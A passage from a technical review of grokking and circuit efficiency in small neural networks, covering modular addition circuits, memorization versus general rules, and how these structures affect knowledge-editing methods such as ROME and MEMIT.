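*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the two circuits may not be cleanly separate. He and colleagues examined a simpler network without attention that added modulo 23. While the network was memorizing, each neuron contained a mixture of frequencies that all grew, producing a distorted version of the wave solution that fitted the training pairs. Weight decay then pruned each neuron towards a single frequency. The weights kept growing overall during the first part of this generalization, whereas in Nanda and colleagues'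 network they shrank throughout circuit formation. If larger networks behave like He and colleagues' network, the memorizing and general circuits share many neurons, and changing one circuit during the transition would probably disturb the other.

### Clocks, pizzas and later revisions

Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the MLP block and what comes out, but not how it gets from one to the other. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks can take more than one route. They called the algorithm described above the *clock*. They then trained transformers to add modulo 59 with attention fixed, so that both numbers always counted equally. These networks can't use attention to multiply coordinates. They average the two points instead, which gives a point somewhere inside the circle, and use its direction to work out the sum. Zhong and colleagues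 called this the *pizza* algorithm, because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices. Its logits have an extra factor:

|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| × cos(w_k(a + b − c))

When the two numbers lie on almost opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the center and the signal nearly vanishes. The network compensates by using other circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A pizza network got 32.8 percent of sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, and 91.4 percent with three. A clock network with three circles got all of them right.

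Networks with stronger attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, while wider layers made the pizza algorithm more likely. Many networks fitted neither description. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, 34 percent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 percent of deeper ones, met a strict criterion for placing numbers on circles. Some of the others placed numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not analyze in detail.

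Later research has found that clocks and pizzas are more alike than they first seemed. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks and found almost the same arrangement at the inputs to the MLP neurons in both types. Even a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock averaged its two points like a pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), however, reports networks that look like clocks, scoring at least 0.976 on a scale where Zhong and colleagues' clock scored 0.85 and their pizza 0.17. Both findings can be true, because that scale depends on the logits, and a network can look like a clock there even if it looks like a pizza at the MLP inputs.

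*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how this can happen. In its pizza networks, each MLP neuron contributes something like one thin rectangle under a curve. The rectangles add up to approximately the area under the curve, which is proportional to cos(w_k(a + b − c)). Weaker waves at twice each key frequency help where the two numbers lie opposite each other, and this makes the final logits resemble a clock's.

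The number of frequencies also varies with the design of the network. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that networks with a trainable embedding use a handful of frequencies, and that the number grows only logarithmically with the modulus. The network studied by He and colleagues had no trainable embedding and used all 11 frequencies available modulo 23. Each of its neurons scores the possible answers with a different bias. In an idealized version of the network, the scores for 7 + 5 add up to a large peak at 12 and two peaks half as high at 14 and 10, which are double the two inputs.

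These revisions change the account of the network's middle more than that of its output. In all the circular solutions, the main signal for an answer depends on the sum, and every pair of inputs with that sum uses the same waves.

### A worked example: one new rule and one exception

The following example is an illustration, not a measured result. It compares two idealized systems. One is a lookup table with a separate entry for each of the 12,769 pairs. The other is a version of the circuit in Nanda and colleagues' network whose logits follow the formula exactly.

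Suppose an editor wants a new rule, under which the answer is always a + b + 1. On each circle, the point for the sum has to move forward by one step:

cos(w_k(a + b + 1)) = cos(w_k(a + b)) cos(w_k) − sin(w_k(a + b)) sin(w_k)

A matching formula gives the new sine. The angle w_k doesn't depend on a or b, so the same rotation works for every pair. The editor can correctly change all 12,769 answers by turning the five circles 44.6, 111.5, 130.6, 133.8 and 165.7 degrees, whereas in the lookup table the editor has to rewrite every entry.

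The comparison makes memorization look harder to edit than it would be in a real network. Adding one to every answer renumbers the answers, so an editor could make the same change in a memorizing network by shifting its 113 sets of output weights by one place, without touching the stored associations. This shortcut would not work for a new rule that isn't a renumbering, though such a rule might not be a simple rotation in the circuit either.

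Now suppose the editor wants 7 + 5 to give 13 and everything else to stay the same. In the lookup table, this takes one new entry. In the circuit, the coordinates that reach the output weights depend only on a + b, so they are identical for 7 + 5, 6 + 6, 100 + 25 and the other 110 pairs that add up to 12. Any change to the output weights that makes 7 + 5 give 13, including a ROME edit, would therefore make all 113 pairs give 13.

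Fourier analysis shows how badly the exception fits the circuit. The correction has to equal 1 for the pair (7, 5) and 0 for every other pair. Written as a sum of waves in a and b, it is

correction(a, b) = (1/12,769) Σ_j Σ_m cos(2π(j(a − 7) + m(b − 5))/113)

where j and m each run from 0 to 112. All 12,769 combinations of j and m contribute equally. The circuit has only waves in a + b, for which j and m are equal, and only at its five key frequencies. Each of these counts twice, as k and as 113 − k, which makes 10 combinations out of 12,769, or less than 0.1 percent. Extra frequencies would not solve the problem. Even with all 56, waves in a + b can separate one sum from another but can't separate 7 + 5 from 6 + 6.

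The exception therefore has to be stored separately from the circuit. The 7 and the 5 are still separate when they enter the network, so one additional neuron might be enough to detect the pair and raise the logit for 13. The network's design limits how narrow the exception can be. He and colleagues' network adds the representations of its two inputs before doing anything else, so it can't distinguish 7 + 5 from 5 + 7, and any exception would have to cover both. In a pizza network, changing the output weights would affect some pairs more strongly than others, depending on the distance between the two numbers, but it would still affect pairs other than the intended one.

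The example relies on an exact rule and a network small enough for researchers to analyze largely by hand. Nanda and colleagues note that larger models solve harder tasks with more and larger circuits. A circuit that handles irregular cases may already contain parts that an editor could use for another exception. The example also assumes that the editor knows the circuit and changes exactly the right weights. Most editing methods rely on gradient descent at some stage, and the analysis does not guarantee that it would find the five rotations or add a separate detector for 7 + 5. It might instead alter the shared weights and damage the network's answers to other sums.

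## Why training favors general circuits, and what happens to exceptions

A network that computes a general rule has to store any exception outside the circuit for that rule. How long the exception lasts depends on how further training affects both the circuit and the stored exception. Varma and colleagues developed the theory of circuit efficiency to explain grokking. It predicts when training builds a general circuit and when it takes one apart.

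### Circuit efficiency

Even after a network answers every training case correctly, its prediction error can still fall, because the error also depends on confidence. Doubling all the logits, for example, widens the gap between the right answer and the others. Larger logits usually require larger weights, but weight decay pushes the weights down. Training settles where the pressure to reduce error balances weight decay.

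Varma and colleagues measure the size of the weights by their *norm*, the square root of the sum of their squares. If two circuits produce the same logits on the training cases, the one with the lower norm is more efficient. In a network that contains both, gradient descent can reduce the total loss by strengthening the efficient circuit and weakening the other, even if no training answer changes.

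On this account, grokking requires three conditions. The task has to allow both a general and a memorizing circuit that fit the training data, and the general circuit has to be both more efficient and slower to learn. The researchers checked that these conditions are enough with a simulation in which two fixed lookup tables stood in for the circuits and gradient descent adjusted only how strongly each counted. With all three conditions met, the loss on unseen cases fell after a delay. It never fell when the general table was less efficient than the memorizing one, and it fell immediately when both could be learned equally fast.

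The same model gives an answer to what becomes of the memorizing circuit. Let w be a circuit's strength and P the norm it needs at strength 1. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^κ, so a circuit of strength w needs a norm of w^(1/κ) × P. The weight decay penalty is then

penalty = (α/2) × Σ (w_i^(1/κ) × P_i)²

If κ is 2 or more, the loss is lowest when the most efficient circuit does all the work. If κ is below 2, each circuit keeps some strength, in proportion to

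P_i^(−2κ/(2−κ))

The simulation used κ = 1.2 and gave the memorizing table twice the norm of the general one. Under the formula, the memorizing table ends up an eighth as strong as the general one, so stored answers can survive in weakened form alongside a general circuit. However, the proof assumes that the circuits agree on every training case, so it doesn't cover exceptions, where they disagree.

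### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues argue that a general circuit should be more efficient because it already handles new training cases correctly. Adding a case requires no extra weight, so the circuit's efficiency should stay the same however large the dataset is. A memorizing circuit needs extra weight to store nearly every new case, so its efficiency should fall as the dataset grows.

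For a handful of cases, memorizing is probably cheaper than building machinery for a rule. Somewhere in between lies a *critical dataset size*, at which the two circuits are equally efficient. A simplified version shows what sets it. Suppose the general circuit has a squared norm of G, and that storing each case adds s to the squared norm of the memorizing circuit. With D cases, weight decay costs (α/2) × G for the general circuit and (α/2) × sD for the memorizing one. The costs are equal when

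D_crit = G / s

The general circuit has a smaller weight-decay penalty than the memorizing one only above this size. Varma and colleagues assume that the memorizing circuit's penalty grows with the number of cases, but not necessarily by a fixed amount per case. α cancels out in their argument too, so they predict that the critical size should not depend on how strong the weight decay is.

The claims about efficiency were tested on transformers trained to add modulo 113. Some networks were given random answers to learn, so they could only memorize. Others were trained on large datasets to produce general circuits, and a check confirmed that more than 95 percent of the size of their logits came from the waves that the addition circuit uses. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm to reach the same logits, while the general networks needed the same norm at every size.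 Efficiency also varied a good deal between networks trained from different random starting weights, perhaps because they settled on different frequencies.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If a general circuit is more efficient than memorization only above the critical dataset size, cutting the training data below that size should undo generalization. Varma and colleagues call this *ungrokking*. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums until they had generalized perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the removed sums collapsed, while accuracy on the remaining ones stayed perfect. In one set of runs, the subsets ranged from 390 to 1,494 sums, and some networks trained on 800 to 1,000 sums (6 to 8 percent of the table) ended at about 70 percent accuracy. The strength of weight decay barely changed the dataset size at which accuracy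 dropped, as the theory predicts. Networks trained on nine other tasks also ungrokked, often to nearly zero accuracy, and for most of these tasks the strength of weight decay again made little difference.

All the sums in the smaller dataset were correct, so further training can destroy a general circuit that has already formed, even when no example contradicts it. This matters for unlearning, which often involves more training on a retain set. If the retain set is too small for training to favor the general circuit over memorization, the network may lose the general ability as well as the data it was meant to forget. But Varma and colleagues trained for a long time with weight decay and only on the smaller dataset, so a short round of fine-tuning might not have the same effect.

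Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong, and a network might generalize late and only partly. Varma and colleagues looked for this *semi-grokking* in 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six clearly showed it at the end of training, including one that finished at 83 percent accuracy. Others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. One network trained on 1,532 sums stayed near 55 percent for about ten million epochs, then rose to 100 percent as its norm suddenly dropped.

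The two experiments gave different critical sizes. One network trained from scratch on about 2,000 sums reached roughly 70 percent accuracy, while networks that had already grokked kept the same accuracy with less than half as many. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the outcome also depends on which circuits happen to form during training. For editing, the gap suggests that general circuits are modestly durable, since a network can keep one on less data than it would need to learn it.

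### Disputes about the role of weight size

The theory relies on weight decay, yet networks sometimes grok without it. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their explanation incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent has a similar but weaker effect. Later measurements of weight norm are mixed. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization in all 14 runs with a clear delay between the two. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) points to counterexamples, including networks that learned modular addition without weight decay while their norm rose.

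In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) consider such cases a refutation. They used *distillation*, which trains one network to match the output probabilities of another. A student network learned addition modulo 107 from a teacher that had grokked addition modulo 113. The student generalized from 20 percent of the sums without weight decay, even as its norm rose. Networks trained on the same data without a teacher failed to generalize. This shows that generalization doesn't require shrinking weights. It is weaker evidence against circuit efficiency, which concerns the size of the logits relative to the norm, because Singh and colleagues tracked only the norm. The teacher's probabilities also give the student information that the bare answers don't contain.

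*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) isolates the norm's effect more directly by rescaling a network's weights after every step to keep their norm fixed. The networks, trained on addition modulo 59, grokked at every norm tested. The median time was 1,492 steps with the norm held 15 percent below its usual value at grokking, and 27,925 steps with it held 30 percent above. Generalizing therefore doesn't require a low norm. This result is compatible with circuit efficiency, since an efficient circuit still produces larger logits than an inefficient one at the same norm.

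The effect largely disappeared in a transformer with *layer normalization*, which rescales the activity inside the network so that the size of most weights no longer determines the size of the outputs. Language models generally use some form of layer normalization. They also combine many circuits, none of which fits all the training data alone, and Varma and colleagues note that efficiency is harder to define in such models. The theory has good support for small networks trained with weight decay, but applying it to language models is an extrapolation.

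### A sparse circuit among idle neurons

Efficiency describes how much weight a circuit uses but not where in the network that weight is. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) looked at individual neurons. Each input in their task was a row of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the right answer was the product of three of them. The network had to learn from 1,000 examples which three positions mattered. It had 1,000 neurons, and much of it was active while it fitted the training data. After it grokked, six neurons were enough to reproduce its answers in three of the five runs, and eight were enough in the other two. The weights of these neurons had grown rapidly around when accuracy jumped, while the other neurons' weights slowly shrank.

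Merrill and colleagues add that the earlier, dense network was "not exactly memorizing". When they trained transformers on modular addition, accuracy on unseen sums was above chance before grokking. It matched the share of sums that a network could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result, as when a network that has stored 7 + 5 answers 5 + 7. Even before grokking, then, editing the stored answer to 7 + 5 might also change the answer to 5 + 7.

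If the sparse circuit responds only to three positions, then any given row is one of 2³⁷ inputs, about 137 billion, that it processes identically. As in modular addition, an exception would need its own detector, which one of the more than 990 nearly idle neurons could provide. To make the output depend on a different position, an editor would have to adjust only the six or eight active neurons. Merrill and colleagues did not try either edit.

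### Learning a rule and its exceptions together

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, tested whether a real network can hold a rule and many exceptions at once. They trained networks on addition modulo 97 after replacing some of the answers with random ones. In their main example, a 500-neuron network saw about 4,700 sums, half of all the possible ones, and 35 percent of those had random answers. No rule predicts random answers, so the network had to memorize roughly 1,650 false sums.

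Without weight decay, the model gave the false answers it had seen in training and got nearly all the unseen sums right. As weight decay increased, it lost the exceptions first and the rule later.

| Weight decay | Unseen sums | False sums from training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all correct | Gives the false answers |
| 5 | Nearly all correct | Gives some false answers and corrects others |
| 15 | Nearly all correct | Gives the true answers instead |
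| 20 | Correct at first, then falls to guessing | Falls to guessing |

At a weight decay of 15, accuracy on the training data levels off near 65 percent because the network no longer gives the false answers assigned to 35 percent of the sums. With regularization (weight decay or another method that discourages memorizing), a network can first fit all the training data and generalize, then suddenly lose the memorized exceptions. At 20, weight decay keeps shrinking the weights until the network loses the rule as well. Doshi and colleagues saw this collapse only in networks that had grokked, and only with certain activation functions and training methods.

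They could also tell which neurons applied the rule and which memorized answers. The weights of neurons that apply the rule follow a wave of a single frequency, while the weights of memorizing neurons mix many frequencies. The researchers scored each neuron by how concentrated its frequencies were and removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the least wave-like neurons, the network stopped giving the false answers but stayed accurate on unseen sums. When they started with the most wave-like neurons, it could no longer apply the rule but still gave the false answers.

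The logits suggest that the memorizing neurons override the rule without removing its answer, much as ROME edits override stored facts. For a sum labeled with a false answer, both the false and the true answer have higher logits than the rest, and the higher of the two becomes the output. Weight decay eliminates memorizing neurons, so the model outputs the true answer instead. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, has a similar effect. Several neurons usually share each frequency of the rule, so the rule still works without a few of them, but memorized answers have no such backup. Batch normalization, which gives each neuron's output an adjustable scale, leaves the memorizing neurons in place but reduces their output.

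The split between neurons is less clean in other networks. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, repeated the experiment modulo 113 with a more common activation function and a different error formula. Even when 80 percent of the training sums had false answers, the network contained the rule, although the false answers largely hid it. When they kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent. Removing whole neurons helped much less. The same neurons therefore seem to carry parts of both the rule and the exceptions. Removing the exceptions would require knowing that the rule consists of waves, and people who edit language models usually lack that kind of knowledge.

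### How false answers differ from edits

Doshi and colleagues treat the loss of the false sums as an improvement, whereas an editor wants to keep the exception. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyzes a simple mathematical model in which the goal is both to learn a rule and to remember facts. Most of the training labels follow the rule, and the rest are random. A linear classifier can't do well on both. More flexible models can, because they have components left over for storing facts, but the amount of regularization that is best for the rule can be too much for the facts. In the paper's experiments with images, the two goals conflicted less in deeper networks.

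The most important difference is that Doshi and colleagues' false answers are in the data from the beginning, so the network learns the rule and the exceptions together. An editor adds an exception to a finished circuit, and their results don't show whether that is easier or harder. Two studies suggest that the order matters. In *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (2026), a network first improved on exceptions, then got several times worse as it learned the rule and applied it to them too, and finally recovered. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), networks that learned the rule first did better on exceptions but slightly worse on cases that follow the rule. The slight drop disappeared once the researchers accounted for which cases the networks had seen most recently. Both studies used ordinary training with many examples, but neither suggests that a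 finished rule prevents a network from learning exceptions.

False answers also stay in the training data throughout, so every step of gradient descent pushes the network to keep them. Training typically stops reinforcing an edit once it moves on to other material. Strong weight decay removed the false answers even though they were still in the training data, so an exception that training no longer reinforces should be even easier to remove.

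### Predictions for editing

None of these experiments edits a trained network, so any implications for editing are inferred. The first is that adding an exception to a general circuit need not be difficult. A network with spare neurons can hold hundreds of exceptions and still apply its rule correctly elsewhere, so high edit success and good locality are possible together.

The more likely problem is that the edit won't last. Suppose an editor adds a detector that makes the model answer 13 for 7 + 5, and training then continues on other sums with weight decay. Training maintains the addition circuit because all those sums use it. Weight decay should shrink the detector, which none of them use, until the answer is 12 again. In a memorizing network, training wouldn't maintain the edited entry either, but the same would be true of any other entry missing from the new data, and there would be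 no rule to bring back the 12. Wen and Zhang found that when edited facts were lost, the original answers rarely returned. If the efficiency account is right, a model that loses an exception to a computed rule should usually return to the rule's answer. The exception might last much longer with little or no weight decay, or if the further training is short.

A rule change should not have this weakness. In the idealized circuit for addition modulo 113, changing the rule to a + b + 1 takes only rotations, which leave the norm of the weights unchanged. The new rule is therefore as efficient as the old one, and weight decay does not push the network to reverse the edit. In the closest test, Singh and colleagues took a network that had grokked arithmetic modulo 113 and trained it further with the modulus 107. It quickly generalized to the new modulus and immediately lost most of its accuracy on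 the old one. They did not run the same test on a network that had only memorized, so the experiment shows that this rule was easy to replace but does not show that grokking made it easier.

The number of examples probably matters too. If an editor demonstrates a new rule with too few cases, it may be more efficient for the network to store them one by one than to change the circuit. It would then learn a list of exceptions to the old rule, and these could fade like the edit to 7 + 5.

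## Editing small transformers that have learned the structure behind their facts

The predictions above come from networks that nobody edited. A few researchers have trained transformers from scratch on invented facts that follow a strict pattern, then edited the models. Because a model can either memorize such facts one by one or learn the pattern and derive them, they are a better test than facts like the location of the Space Needle.

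### Facts arranged in rings

Nishi and colleagues invented 2,048 entities and arranged all of them in three different random circular orders. Each order has eight relations, one for each position up to four places away in either direction. This makes 24 relations and 49,152 facts. If part of the first order runs 5, 90, 12, 7, the entity one place clockwise from 5 is 90, and two places clockwise is 12. A model could store each fact separately, or it could store each entity's position in each order and compute the facts from those positions.

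The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through the facts. For some pairs of mirror-image facts, the training data contained only one, for example that 90 comes after 5 but not that 5 comes before 90. The model learned the structure behind the facts rather than just memorizing them. It recalled 94 to 99 percent of the facts it had seen, depending on the order, and did equally well on the missing mirror images. It also got 79 to 94 percent of unseen combinations of two relations right. When the researchers projected its internal representations into a few dimensions, the entities formed rings in the correct order.

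Nishi and colleagues then changed single facts, using *corrective* edits, which replace a wrong answer with the right one, and *counterfactual* edits, which replace a right answer with an entity one to four places away from it. For each edit, they used one of the other two orders as knowledge for the editing method to protect and held out the last order for testing.

With ROME, corrective edits lowered recall by about 22 percentage points on all three orders. Counterfactual edits lowered it by 1 to 2 points at distance 1, 67 points at distance 2, and 75 to 78 points at distance 4. The table shows the points lost on the order not involved in the edit. PMET is another method that edits MLP blocks.

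| Method | Corrective edits | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 21.8 | 1.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| MEMIT | 6.5 | 1.2 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 3.8 | 0.9 | 47.5 | 59.6 | 66.1 |
| PMET | 2.0 | 1.0 | 43.4 | 44.3 | 52.7 |

The explanation that Nishi and colleagues propose is *representation shattering*. To insert a new fact, an edit distorts the surface on which the model has laid out related entities, and it distorts it more when the new answer lies further from the old one. They measure the distortion as

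R(D∗) = ‖D∗ − D∅‖ / ‖D∅‖

where D∅ lists the distances between the representations of every pair of entities before the edit, D∗ lists them afterwards, and ‖·‖ is the norm. If no distance changes, R is zero. Across corrective edits, R tracked the loss of accuracy closely (r² = 0.905). For counterfactual ROME edits, it rose from 1.8 at distance 1 to 21.9 at distance 2 and 27.9 at distance 4. The link is looser for other methods. Between distances 3 and 4, MEMIT's loss of recall on the uninvolved order grew from 64 to 70 points, while R fell slightly.

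### What the damage can and cannot be blamed on

Much of the damage from ROME's corrective edits must come from the method, which weakens what looks like strong evidence that general structure makes editing harder. If an edit did harm by forcing an exception into a ring, corrective edits should be safe, because they bring the model into line with the ring. But ROME's corrective edits still caused a 22-point drop, compared with only 2 points for PMET's.

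Although the three orders are independent, an edit to one lowered recall on the others by about as much as on the edited one. The model represents each token with only 24 numbers, so the representations of 2,048 entities have to overlap heavily, and a change to one MLP matrix is likely to affect all of them. A wider model might confine the damage to the edited order. The distance also seems too small to explain a loss of 67 points by itself, since two places on an evenly spaced ring of 2,048 entities span only about a third of a degree.

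Nishi and colleagues show that editing damages a learned structure and that this damage goes along with lost accuracy. They don't show that the structure made editing harder, because they didn't edit a model that had only memorized the same facts, and such a model might have lost just as much accuracy. Also, a single counterfactual edit leaves a set of facts that no ring could satisfy, and they didn't try a consistent rearrangement, such as moving an entity to a new place in the ring and updating all the facts that mention it.

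The researchers repeated the test in Llama 3 8B, a language model that had learned a real cycle, the months of the year, which it represents as a ring. They used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another, with every answer one, two or three months too early. Larger shifts distorted the ring more, and the model's score on a general reasoning benchmark gradually declined. The edits also distorted the ring in Mamba, a language model with a different architecture.

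When the shift is one month, the 36 edits amount to a small rule change: "eight months later" means seven, "nine" means eight and "ten" means nine. Feucht and colleagues found that a closely related Llama model turns months into numbers and adds them, so an editor might be able to make this change by altering how the model processes three numbers in questions about months. MEMIT instead wrote 36 separate associations, so the test shows what happens when a computed behavior is edited as if it were a list of facts. The test also didn't compare these edits with edits to 36 unrelated facts, so it can't show how much of the decline came from the cycle.

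The effect of distance was much weaker for facts that don't form a cycle. Nishi and colleagues used ROME to change which country GPT-2 XL assigned to each of 25 European cities. Reassigning a city to the country furthest away in the model's internal layout distorted the layout only about 15 percent more, on average, than reassigning it to the nearest one.

### The same edits in memorizing and structured models

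In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) made the comparison that Nishi and colleagues did not. They invented 1,000 families of ten people, with relations such as husband, mother and son. The training data contained all 36 facts about each of the first 500 families. For the other 500, it left out who the fathers and mothers were, which a model could infer from the remaining facts. For instance, if B is A's husband and C is B's son, then C's father is B.

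The researchers trained 27 transformers with 206 million weights each, using nine strengths of weight decay. Every model learned all the training facts, but those trained with little weight decay did poorly on the missing parents. With more weight decay, some models reached nearly perfect accuracy on the missing parents and others still failed. The models therefore gave the same answers on the training facts but reached them in different ways.

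In the successful models, Kim and colleagues found that a matrix M for each relation could predict which pairs of people it connected. With s and o for the representations of two people,

score = sᵀ M o

is close to 1 if the relation holds between them and close to 0 if it doesn't. The matrices also behaved like the relations themselves. Transposing the matrix for "husband" gave one that worked for "wife", and multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gave one that worked for "father". The unsuccessful models had no such structure.

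Next, the researchers fine-tuned a single MLP matrix until the model named a different member of the same family as a woman's husband. They repeated this for 50 facts and in each of the 12 layers. The edits nearly always succeeded in both kinds of model. In the structured models, related facts usually changed to match: the new husband's wife was now the woman in the edit, and her children had him as their father. These facts hardly ever changed in the memorizing models. Edits also did less damage to unrelated facts in the structured models. Differences in how well the models' matrices predicted their relations accounted for 94 percent of the variation in how well edits spread to related facts.

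This is the most direct evidence so far on how general structure affects editing, and it suggests that structure makes facts easier to edit. The training data contained all the related facts that each edit should also have changed, so the memorizing models presumably stored them as separate entries, which the edit did not change. The structured models used the same representations of people for several relations, so changing those representations for one relation changed the others too.

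The study may not isolate the effect of structure, because the two kinds of model may also have differed in weight decay. The researchers used only one simple editing method. Their models were also much wider than the one Nishi and colleagues edited, with 896 numbers per token instead of 24, which may explain why the edits did so little damage. The researchers counted an edit's spread to related facts as success, but the structured models would have been harder to edit for someone who wanted to change the answer to one question about a marriage and leave the rest of the family as it was. The locality test didn't measure this difficulty because it left out the facts that mention the new husband.

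### How a network learns to combine two facts

Researchers can also use small transformers to study why language models often fail to use an edited fact when answering two-step questions. For example, answering "When was Barack's wife born?" requires one fact to identify Michelle and another to give her birth year, 1964.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 randomly generated facts about 2,000 entities and on many two-step questions. Five percent of the facts were not used in any of the training questions.

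The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps of gradient descent. At that point, it correctly answered at most 9 percent of new two-step questions about the other 95 percent of facts. After about 50 times as much training, it answered almost all of these questions correctly, a clear case of grokking. But even after two million steps, it never learned to combine the facts it had seen only on their own.

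To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a version of causal tracing that changes words in the question instead of adding noise. They also decoded the network's internal states into words. Before grokking, the network seems to have mostly memorized answers, linking "Barack, wife, born" directly to "1964". Its middle layers already contained "Michelle", but this had little influence on the answer. That influence grew during grokking, as the upper layers developed a second lookup. In the finished circuit, the lower layers retrieve "Michelle" and the upper layers retrieve her year of birth.

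Circuit efficiency is a natural explanation for the shift. The network that the researchers analyzed was trained on about 342,000 two-step questions, nine for every fact that could be used in them. Storing every fact and every answer takes about 380,000 entries. The general circuit needs at most 80,000, because it stores each of the 40,000 facts no more than twice, once for each step. With 18 questions per fact, the network reached 96.7 percent accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data.

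Increasing the number of facts without changing this ratio did not speed up generalization. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence against a critical dataset size and propose that the mix of data matters instead. The two accounts are more compatible than this suggests. An addition circuit needs the same capacity however many sums it covers, but a circuit that combines facts must also store them, so it needs more capacity as the dataset grows.

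The general circuit stores two copies of many facts, so an edit in the lower layers could change the answer to "When was Michelle born?" while leaving the copy that answers "When was Barack's wife born?" unchanged. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that ROME did worse in pretrained models when the edited fact came second. The need for a second copy also explains the failure on the 5 percent of facts, because nothing in training led the network to store them in its upper layers.

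Some general circuits need only one copy of each fact. Wang and colleagues also trained networks to compare two entities, such as which of two people is older. These networks looked up both ages at the same time in the lower layers and compared them in the upper layers. They stored each age only once, and they generalized to facts that had never appeared in a comparison during training. Editing a person's age once should then update every comparison involving that person, though the researchers did not test this.

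### New facts in a finished circuit

Running the same layers several times can avoid the need to store facts twice, because both lookups can use the same weights. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, trained such networks on 40,000 facts like those of Wang and colleagues. The networks fitted the training data after about 100,000 steps and eventually learned to combine facts they had seen only individually. They consistently found the intermediate entity for these facts after about 300,000 steps, but needed more than a million to use it reliably.

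He and colleagues then asked whether this long wait had produced a better circuit. They trained another network with additional two-step questions, in which each of the neglected facts appeared in both positions, always paired with a familiar fact. Within 300,000 steps, this network answered the same way as the grokked one, by finding the intermediate entity and then looking up the second fact. A third network got additional questions with the neglected facts only in the second position. Its accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but the intermediate entity did not appear in its middle layers, so a late rise in accuracy is not enough to identify the circuit a network is using.

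Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the networks on 2,000 new facts. They mixed in 8,000 old facts and two-step questions about them, but no two-step questions about the new ones. The networks with the intended circuit could use a new fact in the first step of a question as soon as they had learned it. When the second step required a new fact, they found the right intermediate entity but failed to give the answer. Fixing this required more grokking or much more data about the new facts. The grokked network did no better than the one that had learned the same circuit without the delay. The third network memorized the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones.

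The failure in the second step is surprising in a network that reuses its layers, because a separate copy of the fact in the upper layers can't explain it. The cause may be that the network learned each new fact from a question that named the entity, while in the second step the entity exists only as an internal state. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports that reusing layers improves two-step answers about unfamiliar facts but doesn't make them perfect.

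All 2,000 facts were new, each combining an entity and a relation that the network had not seen together. Changing an existing fact also requires overriding the old answer, so these results may overstate how well overwriting works, even for the first step.

### Overwriting a fact the circuit uses

*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (Niu, 2026) tests overwriting on the same kind of task. It compares an ordinary 12-layer transformer, a network that runs three layers four times, and versions of both with a shared memory. The memory is a set of 128 small MLPs that the network accesses at several points in its computation. Niu trained each design from five random starting points.

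The edits used a method similar to ROME to change first-step facts, such as the fact that Barack's wife is Michelle. Niu counted only edits that changed the answer to the direct question, and only two-step questions that the network had answered correctly before the edit. The table shows how often the two-step answer then changed to the one the new fact implied.

| Network | Learned to combine facts seen only on their own | Two-step answers that followed the edit |
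|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | No | 0–3% |
| Reused layers | Yes | 4–30% |
| Ordinary transformer with shared memory | Yes | 71–96% |
| Reused layers with shared memory | Yes | 78–92% |

The ordinary transformer is the closest thing here to a memorizing network. Niu describes its two-step answers as memorized. If they are, they have no reason to change when a fact they depend on is edited. However, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary transformers learn to combine facts that appear in two-step training questions, and Niu did not check whether these networks had learned to do so.

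The networks with reused layers had generalized in all five runs, yet most edits still failed to carry over to the two-step answers, so a general circuit is evidently not enough. The networks with a memory did much better, which Niu traced to where they store facts. In the network with both reused layers and a memory, a single small MLP supplied most of the information about each fact tested, whether the fact was used in the first or the second step, so an edit there affected both uses.

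Edits to the same network were more precise when Niu changed only one row of numbers in the right MLP. In a separate test on facts the network had answered confidently, these edits always changed the fact, and 99 percent of two-step answers followed the edit. Only about 0.1 percent of randomly chosen other facts changed. Among other facts stored in the same MLP, 6 to 30 percent changed, compared with 78 to 92 percent when Niu edited all 320 rows. With 13 larger MLPs in place of the 128 small ones, 78 percent of two-step answers followed the edit on average.

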